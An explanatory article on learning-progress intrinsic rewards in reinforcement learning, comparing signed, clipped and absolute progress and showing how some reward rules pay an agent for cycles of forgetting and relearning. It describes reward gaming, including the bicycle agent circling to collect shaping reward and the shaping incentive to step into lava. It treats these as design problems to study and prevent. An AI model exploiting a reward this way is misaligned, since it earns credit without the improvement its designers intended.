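# Learning-progress rewards and the incentive to forget and relearn

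## What learning-progress rewards are and how forgetting could pay

A learning-progress reward is a number that a machine-learning system receives for getting better at something. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program, the *agent*, tries actions, receives a reward after each one and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. The reward usually measures success at an outside task, such as scoring a point or completing a maze. A learning-progress reward instead measures improvement, such as more accurate predictions over the last thousand steps or a higher success rate at some task. The problem is that skills can also decline, so the agent could be rewarded again for relearning what it had forgotten.

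An *intrinsic* reward depends on the agent's own learning or experience, not on success at an outside task. The term comes from psychology, where the concept is central to accounts of spontaneous exploration and curiosity (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007, *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*). Engineers adopted it because outside rewards can be too rare to guide learning. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the example of an agent rewarded only when it finds the exit of a maze. Until then it has almost nothing to learn from, and wandering at random is a slow way to find the exit. The usual remedy is to add a weighted intrinsic reward to the outside one, which gives the agent a reason to explore in the meantime.

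Many agents contain a *world model*, which predicts the next observation from the current observation and the chosen action. *Prediction error* is the difference between the predicted and actual observations. *Competence* is how well the agent performs a given task, usually measured by its success probability or average score. *Learning progress* is the change in prediction error or competence over a stated interval. The interval matters because an agent can be better than it was yesterday but worse than it was an hour ago.

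### From error to improvement

Before anyone proposed rewarding progress, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1990 that an agent be rewarded whenever its world model made a mistake. The agent would seek out situations that the model predicted badly. As the model trained on them, its errors would shrink, and so would the reward. The agent would then move on to something it could not yet predict.

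Rewarding prediction error works only if large errors lead to learning. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, later called that assumption implicit and optimistic. Some errors never shrink. An agent watching a screen of random static will predict the next frame as badly on the thousandth viewing as on the first, so a reward for error keeps it there indefinitely. This can happen even without true randomness. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, describe a robot that runs fast against a wall again and again because it cannot predict the bounce. Classical mechanics determines the bounce completely, but to predict it the robot would need to know every physical property of its own body and of the wall.

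A year after the original proposal, Schmidhuber corrected it in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), keeping the world model but changing what the agent earned reward for. An added confidence module learns to estimate how reliable the world model's predictions are in each situation. After every observation, the program updates both the world model and the confidence module, and the agent's reward is the change in estimated reliability. The agent learns to choose actions that maximize future changes of this kind, with later changes counting for less.

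Static now earns almost no reward, because the model predicts it as badly after watching it as before. Anything the model already predicts well also earns almost none. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes both cases. An agent that sits in the dark soon has perfectly predictable input, and an agent facing white noise has input it can never predict, so neither has anything left to learn. The invented numbers below show how the two reward rules treat these cases and a third, a pattern the model can learn but has not yet learned.

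| What the agent watches | Error before training | Error after training | Reward for error, at the start | Reward for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White noise | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| A learnable pattern | 50 | 10 | 50 | 40 |

At the start, the reward for error is the same for the noise and the pattern. The reward for improvement differs between them only after some training, so the agent has to sample a situation before it can tell whether the situation is worth its time. What it learns may carry over to situations it hasn't seen. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes an imaginary world of red boxes, each holding a new but easily learned geometric pattern, and blue boxes, each holding white noise. After opening a few of each, the agent needs only the simple rule of opening the next unopened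 red box.

The 1991 paper tested the idea in a small artificial world with 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly fixed. It measured how well the model predicted the fixed reactions. With the progress reward, the prediction error fell ten times faster than with random search in the best case. Because the experiment did not compare the progress reward with the 1990 reward, it supports directed exploration in general more firmly than it supports rewarding improvement instead of error. The case for that change rests mainly on the argument about noise.

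Researchers are still working on the noise problem, now called the "noisy-TV problem". Hou and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that no amount of data would. They report that most methods for telling the two apart need either strong assumptions about the environment or a great deal of experience before they filter out the noise. Their own method builds on the 1991 idea. One network predicts the next observation. A second network estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the actual current error. They use the second network because a single before-and-after comparison fluctuates and can be negative even when the model has learned something.

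Hou and colleagues tested their agent on digit images, a 3D maze and Atari games, all with noise added. They report that it explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games than comparison agents with other intrinsic rewards. They designed the experiments to answer questions about speed of convergence, coverage and score, but not about forgetting.

### An agent that chooses its own experience

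The 2007 robots of Oudeyer and colleagues show in detail how a progress reward affects behaviour. The robot stores all its experiences and gradually divides the range of possible situations into regions. Each region has its own small predictor, called an expert, and a record of that expert's past errors. Progress in a region is the recent fall in its smoothed error. The robot compares errors only within a region, so that switching from a hard activity to an easy one does not count as learning. At each step it samples some possible actions, looks up which region each would lead into, and usually takes the one whose region has recently shown the most progress. It sometimes acts at random, which keeps the records for neglected regions from becoming entirely out of date.

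The first experiment was a simulation. A two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy that responded to sound, and had to predict its distance from the toy after each action. Sounds in one band of frequencies made the toy move at random, which left nothing to learn. Sounds in another band made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always about zero, which was easy to learn. In the third band the toy stood still and the distance depended on the robot's wheel speeds, which took longer to learn. The robot knew none of this in advance. For about 250 steps it made sounds in all three bands equally often. It then concentrated on the band that made the toy jump and, once it could predict that well, shifted to the band in which the toy stood still. After the first 250 steps, it made sounds in the unlearnable band only when it acted at random.

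To measure what the robot had learned, the experimenters stopped every 100 actions, froze the predictor and tested it on examples collected beforehand from the harder learnable band. Over 100 repetitions, the progress-driven robot reached its final accuracy about 2.6 times sooner than a robot acting at random, and its final error was lower. In the run that the paper plots, random action was ahead early on, because a third of random sounds fell in the tested band while the progress-driven robot was still exploring the easy one. A version that went wherever it expected the largest error spent its early time in useless situations.

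The other experiment used a Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could knock so that it swung. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash, but nobody had programmed biting or bashing as a goal. Its sensors detected only whether an object was visible, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. One run on the real robot took nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them and ran it 200 times. The robot went through a period of regularly successful biting in every run and a period of regularly successful bashing in 78% of runs. In 34% of runs, it followed the full sequence the experimenters had defined, in which it first looked around, then went through a phase of biting without a suitable target before a phase of biting with one,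 and likewise for bashing.

These results are good evidence that a progress reward can steer a robot past noise and through tasks of rising difficulty. They are much weaker evidence about forgetting, because the robot had little opportunity to forget. Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own expert to avoid the forgetting that occurs with a single shared predictor, and in these experiments the experts worked by looking up the most similar stored examples, so learning to bash did not overwrite what the robot knew about biting. In the plotted run, the robot took up successful biting, left it and took it up again. With predictors of this kind, that pattern is poor evidence that the robot lost the skill and relearned it, although it looks that way on a graph. The robot also chose every action for the progress it expected at the very next step. This simplification was meant to keep the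 results easy to interpret, but it also meant that the robot could not give up something now in order to gain from it later.

### A teacher that chooses tasks

Learning progress can also guide a program, the *teacher*, that selects tasks for another model, the *learner*, to train on. Schmidhuber pointed out at the end of the 1991 paper that a method for finding the experiences from which a model will learn most can also be used to choose training examples for any learning system.

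Suppose the learner is a model practising arithmetic. It solves 95% of additions both before and after a round of training, so the teacher gets no reward for setting more addition. It solves no integral calculus problems before or after, so calculus earns no reward yet either. On long division it improves from 20% to 35%, so the teacher sets more long division. This is the noise argument applied to competence instead of prediction error. The reward steers the teacher away from tasks the model has already learned and tasks that are still too hard for it. Many different rules can turn these figures into a choice of the next task, but they all favour tasks on which the score is changing.

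An agent that picks its own actions earns reward for changes in its own model, whereas a teacher earns reward for changes in the learner's model and also controls what the learner practises. If the learner loses skills that it does not practise, the teacher can cause that loss just by setting other work.

### Why neural networks forget

Most current learners are neural networks, and they do lose skills this way. A network holds everything it has learned in one large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training on a new task changes weights that older tasks depend on. When the mix of training data changes, performance on the earlier material can therefore collapse, an effect known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, cite work on it going back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. They found forgetting in every kind of deep learning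 they examined, including reinforcement learning. In a small demonstration where a single-layer network learned to classify points in two stages, their measure of forgetting rose sharply when the task changed. Mixing old examples back into training, known as replay, reduces the problem, but replaying more examples takes more memory and computation.

Sanati and colleagues define forgetting as a loss of consistency in the learner's own predictions from one update to the next, not as a drop in test scores. They note that a learner can lose knowledge with no immediate change in performance. A progress reward is cruder because it responds only to the error or score that the designer has chosen to track, so forgetting and relearning affect it only when they make that figure worse or better.

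### The tutor's contract

A family agrees to pay their daughter's tutor ten euros for every point her score on a French vocabulary test rises from one month to the next, with no deduction if it falls. Between September and October her score rises from 40 to 70, and the tutor earns 300 euros. In November they study geography instead, and by the end of the month her French score is back at 40. In December they return to vocabulary, she reaches 70 again, and the tutor earns another 300 euros. If this continues, by April the family will have paid four times for the same 30 points, and the daughter will know no more French than she did in October.

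A tutor who had kept her at 70 all winter would have earned 300 euros. Raising her score to 80 or 90 would have earned more, but those points are probably harder to gain than the thirty she has already learned once. So the contract pays for relearning but not for retention. If the contract had deducted ten euros for each lost point, every round after October would have netted zero. A program that is rewarded for recovery and not penalized for loss is in the tutor's position, and if it chooses its own experience, it is also the pupil.

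It is easy to say that such a contract "rewards forgetting", and the phrase runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the contract *would pay* for a fall and recovery if one took place. Reading the terms is enough to check this, without observing any tutor or pupil. For a program, the equivalent is to work through the reward rule on a made-up sequence of scores.

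Test results would show that competence fell and recovered, but not why. The daughter might lose her French every summer no matter who taught her or on what terms. Neural networks also forget and relearn under training methods that contain no progress reward, sometimes by design. *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (Zhou, Vani and colleagues, 2022) studies training that repeatedly removes information from a network and then lets it relearn. It argues that this can leave the network better than before, because the features that survive are those useful under many conditions. When the network does improve, the process is not a *forgetting cycle*, which covers only a loss and recovery that leave competence where it began. A network's scores can therefore dip and recover under a harmless reward, and even as part of useful training.

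The strongest claim is that the tutor drops vocabulary *because* the relearning will pay. This requires the tutor to control what the pupil practises and to have connected the geography lessons in November with the fee in December. Similarly, a program needs actions that affect what gets forgotten and a way of learning that looks far enough ahead to link a present loss to a later reward. The 2007 robot looked only one step ahead, so it could not make that link.

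A program that looks only one step ahead can still earn reward for relearning what it forgot. Suppose such a robot used a single neural network as its predictor, and practice at bashing had damaged its predictions about biting. A few random bites would give the network some training on biting again, its error there would begin to fall, and the robot would bite more because it favors activities where error is falling. It would earn reward for the recovery even though it had not caused the loss on purpose. A system can waste much of its training this way without aiming to forget, and a designer who wants to stop the waste does not need to prove intent. But anyone who claims that the learner is exploiting its reward needs to show that its choices depend on the reward for recovery, for instance by removing that reward and checking whether the choices change.

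## Counting gains and losses: signed, clipped and absolute progress

Suppose the designer of a reward wants to check whether a learner would gain reward by forgetting and relearning. The designer gives the learner the same test at regular intervals and records the error each time. E(0) is the error at the start, E(1) is the error at the next measurement, and so on up to E(T) at the end. The designer must decide how a rise in error affects the reward.

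*Signed progress* is the old error minus the new one, E(t−1) − E(t), so a fall in error earns a positive reward and a rise of the same size earns an equally large negative one. *Clipped progress*, the rule in the tutor's contract, is the same quantity with negative values replaced by zero. *Absolute progress* is the size of the change in either direction. Under it, the family would owe the tutor 300 euros for November, when their daughter lost her French, as well as for December, when she relearned it. Some teacher programs nevertheless use absolute progress to choose tasks, because a falling score can point to a skill that needs practice. Some papers call clipped progress "unidirectional" and absolute progress "bidirectional".

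Let G be the sum of all the falls in error during a run, and L the sum of all the rises. Signed progress totals G − L, clipped progress totals G, and absolute progress totals G + L. The clipped total therefore exceeds the real improvement by L, and the absolute total exceeds it by 2L. Take a learner whose error goes 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2:

| Interval | Change in error | Signed | Clipped | Absolute |
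|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forgetting | 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Relearning | 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Total after k further cycles | | 0.6 | 1.2 + 0.6k | 1.8 + 1.2k |

After ten further cycles, the clipped total is 7.2 and the absolute total is 13.8, but the learner's error is 0.2, the same as after the first interval.

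### Why signed progress cancels

The signed total stays at 0.6 however many cycles the learner goes through. To see why, write out the sum:

[E(0) − E(1)] + [E(1) − E(2)] + … + [E(T−1) − E(T)] = E(0) − E(T)

Every error between the first and the last appears twice, once with a minus sign at the end of one interval and once with a plus sign at the start of the next. These terms cancel, which makes this a *telescoping sum*. The total depends only on the first and last errors. If the error can't fall below some minimum, the total can't exceed the starting error minus that minimum.

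Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, turn this identity into a theorem about intrinsic rewards. "Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes it. A "sealed audit" is a fixed test made of evaluation data that the learner cannot select, alter or train on. They conclude that no behaviour can keep raising the signed total on such a test forever while true performance stagnates. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The mathematics is elementary, and the paper is mainly useful to a designer for its list of conditions: one error function throughout, negative rewards kept in the total, and a lower limit on the error.

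Mittal and Gupta show what happens without the negative rewards by constructing a model that alternates between a better state and a worse one. Under clipped progress, each return to the better state earns a positive reward and each departure earns zero, so the total reward grows in proportion to time with no net improvement.

They also ran the comparison as an experiment with 20 random seeds. Clipped reward averaged 1.417, with a standard deviation of 0.088. Signed reward averaged −0.072, with a standard deviation of 0.042, so the models ended slightly worse than they began. The difference of about 1.49 is L, the total deterioration that the clipped rule left out. Absolute progress on the same runs would have averaged about 2.9.

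The experimenters imposed this cycle by moving the model back and forth between states, then applied both rules to the result. No agent discovered the cycle or chose it for the reward. The conclusion that clipped progress "farms" cycles of forgetting and relearning therefore goes beyond what the test shows. The experiment confirms that the clipped rule would reward such a cycle, which the algebra had already established.

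Clipped progress can reward a learner even when it isn't changing. Suppose its true error stays at 0.5 but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. About half of the measured changes will look like improvements. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, clipped progress gives an average reward of about 0.011 per interval, or roughly 1.1 over a hundred intervals. That is nearly twice the reward for the real improvement from 0.8 to 0.2. With signed progress, the noise in all but the first and last measurements cancels out.

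### When later rewards count for less

Most reinforcement-learning agents add up rewards using a *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), which reduces the value of a reward for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its full value, and a reward two steps away counts for 81%. A loss and the recovery that follows it then carry different weights, so they no longer cancel exactly in the signed total.

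Each loss comes before the relearning that reverses it, so discounting gives the loss more weight. Under signed progress, an agent that learns, forgets and relearns forever earns 0.6 − 0.54 + 0.486 − …, which adds up to 0.6/1.9, or about 0.32. Clipped progress drops the negative terms, so the agent earns 0.6 + 0.486 + …, which adds up to 0.6/0.19, or about 3.16.

| Behaviour, with γ = 0.9 | Signed | Clipped | Absolute |
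|---|---|---|---|
| Learn once and stay competent | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Alternate forever | 0.32 | 3.16 | 6.00 |

The signed result does not depend on these particular numbers. Let competence be one minus the error, and write c(0), c(1), c(2) and so on for its successive values. The discounted signed total is

[c(1) − c(0)] + γ[c(2) − c(1)] + γ²[c(3) − c(2)] + …

Here c(1) appears once with weight 1 and once with weight −γ, so its net weight is 1 − γ. The net weight of c(2) is γ(1 − γ), that of c(3) is γ²(1 − γ), and so on. Collecting terms gives

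(1 − γ)[c(1) + γc(2) + γ²c(3) + …] − c(0)

The weights in the first part add up to one, so the whole expression is a time-weighted average of the agent's competence minus its starting level. With γ = 0.9, the first measurement after the start counts for 10% of the average, the second for 9%, and the third for 8.1%.

An average can't be higher than the largest value in it. Any dip below a level the agent could have kept lowers the average, so a cycle that ends where it began never beats staying competent. A dip can still be worthwhile if it leads to higher competence. Suppose an agent with competence 0.8 can either stay there, for an average of 0.8, or drop to 0.2 for one step and then stay at 1.0 for good. With γ = 0.9 the second option averages 0.92, which is better than staying, but with γ = 0.5 it averages only 0.6, which is worse. Signed progress can therefore still favor useful forgetting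 of the kind Zhou and colleagues study, if γ is high enough.

The rules also differ in how far ahead an agent would need to look to exploit them. Suppose an agent has reached an error of 0.2 and can either stay there or do something that raises its error back to 0.8. Under absolute progress, raising the error earns 0.6 immediately, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead, as Oudeyer's robots did, would prefer it to staying. Under clipped progress, raising the error earns nothing, and the agent has to look two steps ahead to find the discounted reward of 0.54 for relearning. Under signed progress, the two steps total −0.06.

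That deduction can influence only the choice that causes the loss. If a skill has already faded for some other reason, relearning it earns the full 0.6 under all three rules, so signed progress does not stop a short-sighted agent from pursuing that reward.

Even with clipped progress, an agent can sometimes earn more by learning new material than by cycling. The cycle in the example earns 0.6 every two steps, an average of 0.3 per step, so an agent that could learn new material at 0.4 per step would earn more by learning it. Cycling becomes attractive when the remaining material is harder to learn than what the agent could relearn, which tends to happen late in training.

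### When the charge goes missing

A designer can choose signed progress and still pay for cycles, if the loss happens while nobody is counting.

One way is for the loss to come after the *horizon*, the last step whose reward the agent takes into account. A pupil who crams for an exam and forgets everything the following week still keeps the mark. Discounting does not prevent this, because when the sum stops at step T, the last measurement gets all the weight that later measurements would have had, as if the learner stayed at that level forever. With γ = 0.9 and three intervals, the weights in the average are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.81.

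The other way is for the designer to reset the baseline after the loss. Suppose training runs in separate periods, each with its own opening measurement. In the first period, the error falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the learner earns 0.6. The learner then trains on something else, and its error climbs back to 0.8. The second period starts from this new baseline, so relearning earns another 0.6. Each period follows the signed rule, but the total reward exceeds the overall improvement by 0.6, the amount the error rose between periods. To subtract that rise from the reward, the designer has to compare each period's opening measurement with the previous period's closing measurement.

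The reward in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) shows the effect of a reset clearly, although it measures needs rather than learning. The agent has four simulated needs, each of which grows over time and shrinks when the agent does something relevant, such as picking up an object. A weighted sum of the squared needs is called the *drive*, and the reward at each step is the drop in drive. This is signed progress with the drive in place of the error. When all the weights are positive, the total reward for an episode can't exceed the drive at the start, whatever the agent's behaviour or the discount factor. But every episode begins with all four needs at 0.5, so the same maximum is available again each time. The paper also points out that an agent able to set its needs to zero at the first step would collect the whole amount at once, so telescoping limits how much the agent can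 earn without ensuring that it earns it in the intended way.

Capping the size of a single reward can also stop gains and losses from cancelling. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, train language models on tasks such as online shopping. Another model reads each attempt and marks which conditions of the task the agent has met, such as the right product type or size. The reward is the signed change in the weighted share of conditions met, which telescopes. However, most of their configurations cap each step's change at 0.3 in either direction to keep single steps from dominating.

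Suppose an order has five equally weighted conditions, three of which are options the shopper selects on the product page. The shopper meets all five, then leaves the page without buying and loses the three options. Progress falls by 0.6 in one step, but the cap limits the penalty to 0.3. The shopper then returns and selects the options again one at a time, receiving a reward of 0.2 for each. The shopper ends with the same five conditions met and a net reward of 0.3. This example concerns progress through a task, but the same cap on a learning-progress reward would have the same effect whenever skills collapse quickly and recover slowly, as they often do in neural networks after a change of task. Chen and colleagues state that clipping need not preserve the telescoping identity, and they do not claim that their capped reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

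Dividing progress by time causes a similar mismatch. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) describes a teacher whose reward is, in one version, the decrease in the learner's loss (its training error). Because the aim is to learn quickly, the teacher divides the decrease by the time needed to process the training example, which the paper approximates by the length of the longest input sequence. If a designer applied that division to signed progress on a fixed test, the penalty for a drop of 0.6 during a long example could be a tenth of the reward for a gain of 0.6 during a short one, so the two wouldn't cancel even though their signs were right. Discounting per unit of time could provide some of the same incentive to learn quickly, since the weighted average above already favours reaching competence early.

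### Potential-based shaping and the bicycle that circled

Researchers met this accounting problem in the 1990s, when they rewarded agents for getting closer to a goal. Adding such a reward to the task's own reward is called *reward shaping*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and losing none on the rest.

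This is clipped progress, with distance in place of error. The agent learned this cycle through training because the reward favoured it, whereas the cycle in the 2026 experiment was imposed. The bicycle is therefore better evidence that reinforcement learning can find and keep to a cycle when the reward ignores losses. It is still not evidence about forgetting, because a cyclist can undo progress towards a place by turning the handlebars, while an agent may have no action that reliably undoes a skill.

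*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture by Klassen (2016), gives a small example of how rewarding only forward steps can go wrong. An agent has to move along a short path to a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point for each step before that. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. With no discounting and no time limit, the agent can earn more by repeating the round trip indefinitely than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every step back, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

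Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general solution. The designer assigns every state a number called its *potential*, written Φ (phi), such as minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They proved that adding a reward of this form leaves the set of best *policies* (rules for choosing actions) unchanged. They also traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lack this form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the converse carefully: a bonus that depends only on the transition and preserves the best policies in every environment must have the potential-based form, apart from a rescaling of the original reward.

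Potential-based shaping is identical to signed progress if the potential is the learner's competence and there is no discounting. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) trains a teacher to bring a student model to a required level of performance quickly, and adds the change in the student's performance at each step to the teacher's reward. The paper calls this addition potential-based shaping and concludes that it does not change the best teaching policy.

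With discounting, there is a difference of one term, which matters more than it looks. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits the shaping reward into a plain difference, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and a further amount, (γ − 1)Φ(s′). For a positive potential, the second part is a small charge for as long as the agent holds it. In the running example, competence rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The learning step earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52, and every step at competence 0.8 after that costs 0.08. The discounted totals come out as follows:

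| Behaviour, with γ = 0.9 | Signed progress | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Never learn | 0 | −0.2 |
| Learn once and stay competent | 0.60 | −0.2 |
| Alternate forever | 0.32 | −0.2 |

Over an unlimited future, the shaping total is minus the starting potential whatever the agent does, so no policy can raise it by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns against overstating this as "a cycle earns no shaping reward". Individual steps around a loop can earn some, and the learning step here earns 0.52.

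Exact shaping therefore creates no incentive for or against either cycles or learning. It can help a learning algorithm find a good policy for some other reward, but on its own it gives the agent no reason to prefer competence. Plain signed progress does give the agent a reason, through the time-weighted average, but adding it to an outside task with discounting may change the best policy. The agent may put off the task to become competent sooner, or keep protecting its competence when using it would serve the task better. Designers should include the holding charge if they only want to speed up training on an outside task, and leave it out if they want improvement for its own sake.

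*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2017 result by Grześ that, when episodes are finite, the guarantee holds only if the potential of every final state is zero. This would defeat the purpose of a progress reward, because the agent would lose the reward for its final competence just as the episode ended, and final competence is usually what the designer wants to reward.

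Setting the final potential to zero can also create strange incentives during an episode. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* describes an agent that must cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal as a share of the starting distance, so halfway there it is −0.5. Stepping into the lava at that point ends the episode, which raises the potential to zero and earns 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over the whole episode, the discounted shaping total is the same for dying as for reaching the goal, so the theorem holds and only the task reward separates the two. But an agent that is still learning, or that looks only a few steps ahead, sees a larger immediate shaping reward for the lava.

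Every argument from total reward, including the one for signed progress, shows only which behaviour earns the most over the whole period. A particular learning algorithm may not find that behaviour, and it may fall into worse ones while searching.

### Rewards for changing one's beliefs

Some intrinsic rewards measure how much the learner has changed rather than its error, on the view that a model still revising its estimates is still learning. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "amount of learning" and separates it from learning progress because it carries no penalty when errors get worse. One version rewards the size of the change in the model's weights. Another, called Bayesian surprise, rewards the distance between the learner's beliefs before and after an observation. This distance is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler or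 *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

A distance is never negative, so a learner earns reward for changing its mind in either direction. Suppose a learner raises its estimate of the chance that a door is locked from 20% to 80%, then lowers it back to 20%. Each revision has a KL divergence of 1.2 bits, so the round trip earns 2.4 bits and leaves the learner with its original belief. If its estimates keep oscillating, the reward behaves like absolute progress, and the total has no upper limit. Linke and colleagues note that taking absolute values can turn several progress measures into measures of the amount of learning. They advise care, because the designer probably does not want to reward predictions for getting worse.

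Their experiments included a simple learner that shows how easily oscillation arises. At each step the agent picks one of several unknown quantities and receives a sample of it, and the learner for that quantity moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the sample. Some quantities are pure noise around a constant average. Because the fraction is fixed, the estimate of such a quantity never settles, and each new sample moves it up or down. If the fraction is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate moves by about 0.08 per sample on average. Rewarding the size of each movement would give a total reward of about 80 over a thousand samples, even though the estimate stops improving after the first few dozen. Learning a noiseless quantity whose value is 50, starting from an estimate of zero, would give a total reward of 50.

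An exact Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possible hypothesis, the *prior*, and updates these by the rules of probability after every observation to get the *posterior*. The standard measure of its uncertainty is *entropy*, which is 3 bits for eight equally likely hypotheses and falls to zero when only one is left. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines *information gain* as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. This is signed progress with uncertainty in place of error, and it telescopes. In the door example, the entropy is the same at 20% as at 80%, so the learner earns nothing for either revision under this definition.

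A single observation can leave even an exact Bayesian less certain, for instance when it contradicts a confident belief. But the learner cannot expect to lose certainty on average, given its beliefs before the observation. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) includes a proof that the expected information gain of an observation is never negative under exact updating, and is zero when the observation is irrelevant to the question. Clipping negative values to zero would therefore not change a reward equal to the expected gain.

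*AIXIjs* (2017) explains that the expected fall in entropy equals the expected KL divergence, averaged over the learner's beliefs about what it will observe. So although a reward based on KL divergence counts movement in both directions, an exact Bayesian's expected total from it is the same as its expected total fall in entropy. That total is the starting entropy minus the expected final entropy, because the intermediate entropies cancel. Entropy over a list of separate hypotheses can't go below zero, so the expected total can't exceed the entropy of the prior. For the learner with eight equally likely hypotheses, the limit is 3 bits, however long it observes and whatever it chooses to observe.

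*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) relies on this bound to limit exploration. The agent sometimes explores by handing control to a human mentor and learning from what the mentor does. The probability that it does so depends on how much information it expects to gain. Because the sum of the expected gains is finite, the paper can prove that the squared probabilities of exploring also have a finite expected sum, so the agent must explore less and less.

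The bound holds in expectation, so the KL total could exceed 3 bits on an unlucky run where the evidence points one way and then the other. It also assumes that the learner retains all the evidence it has seen and that the truth stays the same. A neural network neither updates exactly nor retains everything, so it can lose information through catastrophic forgetting and then gain it again.

Designers sometimes build this in on purpose. Linke and colleagues' version of Bayesian surprise widens the learner's uncertainty again after every update, because some of the quantities in their experiments drift over time and old samples become unreliable. This is a sensible way to track these changes, but it also means that the prior's entropy no longer limits the total reward.

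The drifting quantities are also the best argument against using signed progress everywhere. If a quantity drifts while the agent is busy elsewhere, the agent's error rises even though the agent did nothing to cause it. Keeping the estimate up to date is useful, but the signed total for that work stays near zero over a long period because the error ends about where it began. Linke and colleagues found that rewards requiring improvement could lead to worse behaviour on such problems. In their comparison of 14 intrinsic rewards, the most reliable were simple measures of the amount of learning, such as weight change, combined with learners that adjust their own learning rate. Such a learner takes smaller steps when its errors keep changing sign, which suggests noise, and larger steps when they keep the same sign.

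That adjustment removes the reward for jitter, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the reward for a slow cycle of forgetting and relearning. During relearning, the errors point the same way for many steps in a row, just as they do the first time. The experiments could not have revealed this problem because each quantity had its own learner, much as each region had its own expert in Oudeyer's robots, so practice on one quantity could not damage what the agent knew about another.

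## Choosing the data on which progress is measured

Signed progress cancels a loss against the later recovery only if the designer measures both on the same data. Suppose a robot uses one neural network to predict the results of biting and bashing, and each round of practice at one ruins its predictions about the other. A program can compare the network's error before and after each round either on the examples the robot has just practised or on a fixed test with equal numbers of biting and bashing examples.

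| Round | Biting error | Bashing error | Reward on practised examples | Reward on fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bashing practice | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Biting practice | 0.8 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both reward columns use signed progress. But when the program measures only practised examples, the robot earns 0.6 per round as long as it keeps alternating, because each loss occurs on examples that the program isn't measuring at the time.

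### The agent's recent experience

Recent experience is the cheapest data to measure progress on, because the agent has already collected it. The robots of Oudeyer and colleagues used it in a form that happens to charge for forgetting. Each time the robot acted in one of its regions (groups of similar situations), it added the prediction error to that region's record. Let m(n) be the average error over a fixed number of visits to the region, ending with visit n. Progress at visit n is then

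m(n − τ) − m(n)

where τ (tau) is a fixed number of visits. The counter n advances only when the robot visits that region. However long the robot stays away, the program compares its first errors on return with the average from just before it left.

This made little difference in 2007 because the robots' predictors stored examples and barely forgot, but it would matter with a neural network. Suppose each average covers two visits, τ is 2, and the error was steady at 0.2 before the robot left. The network forgot while the robot was away, and the robot now relearns over four visits.

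| Visit after return | Error | Latest average | Average two visits earlier | Progress | Progress if the old record is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | none |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 | none |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
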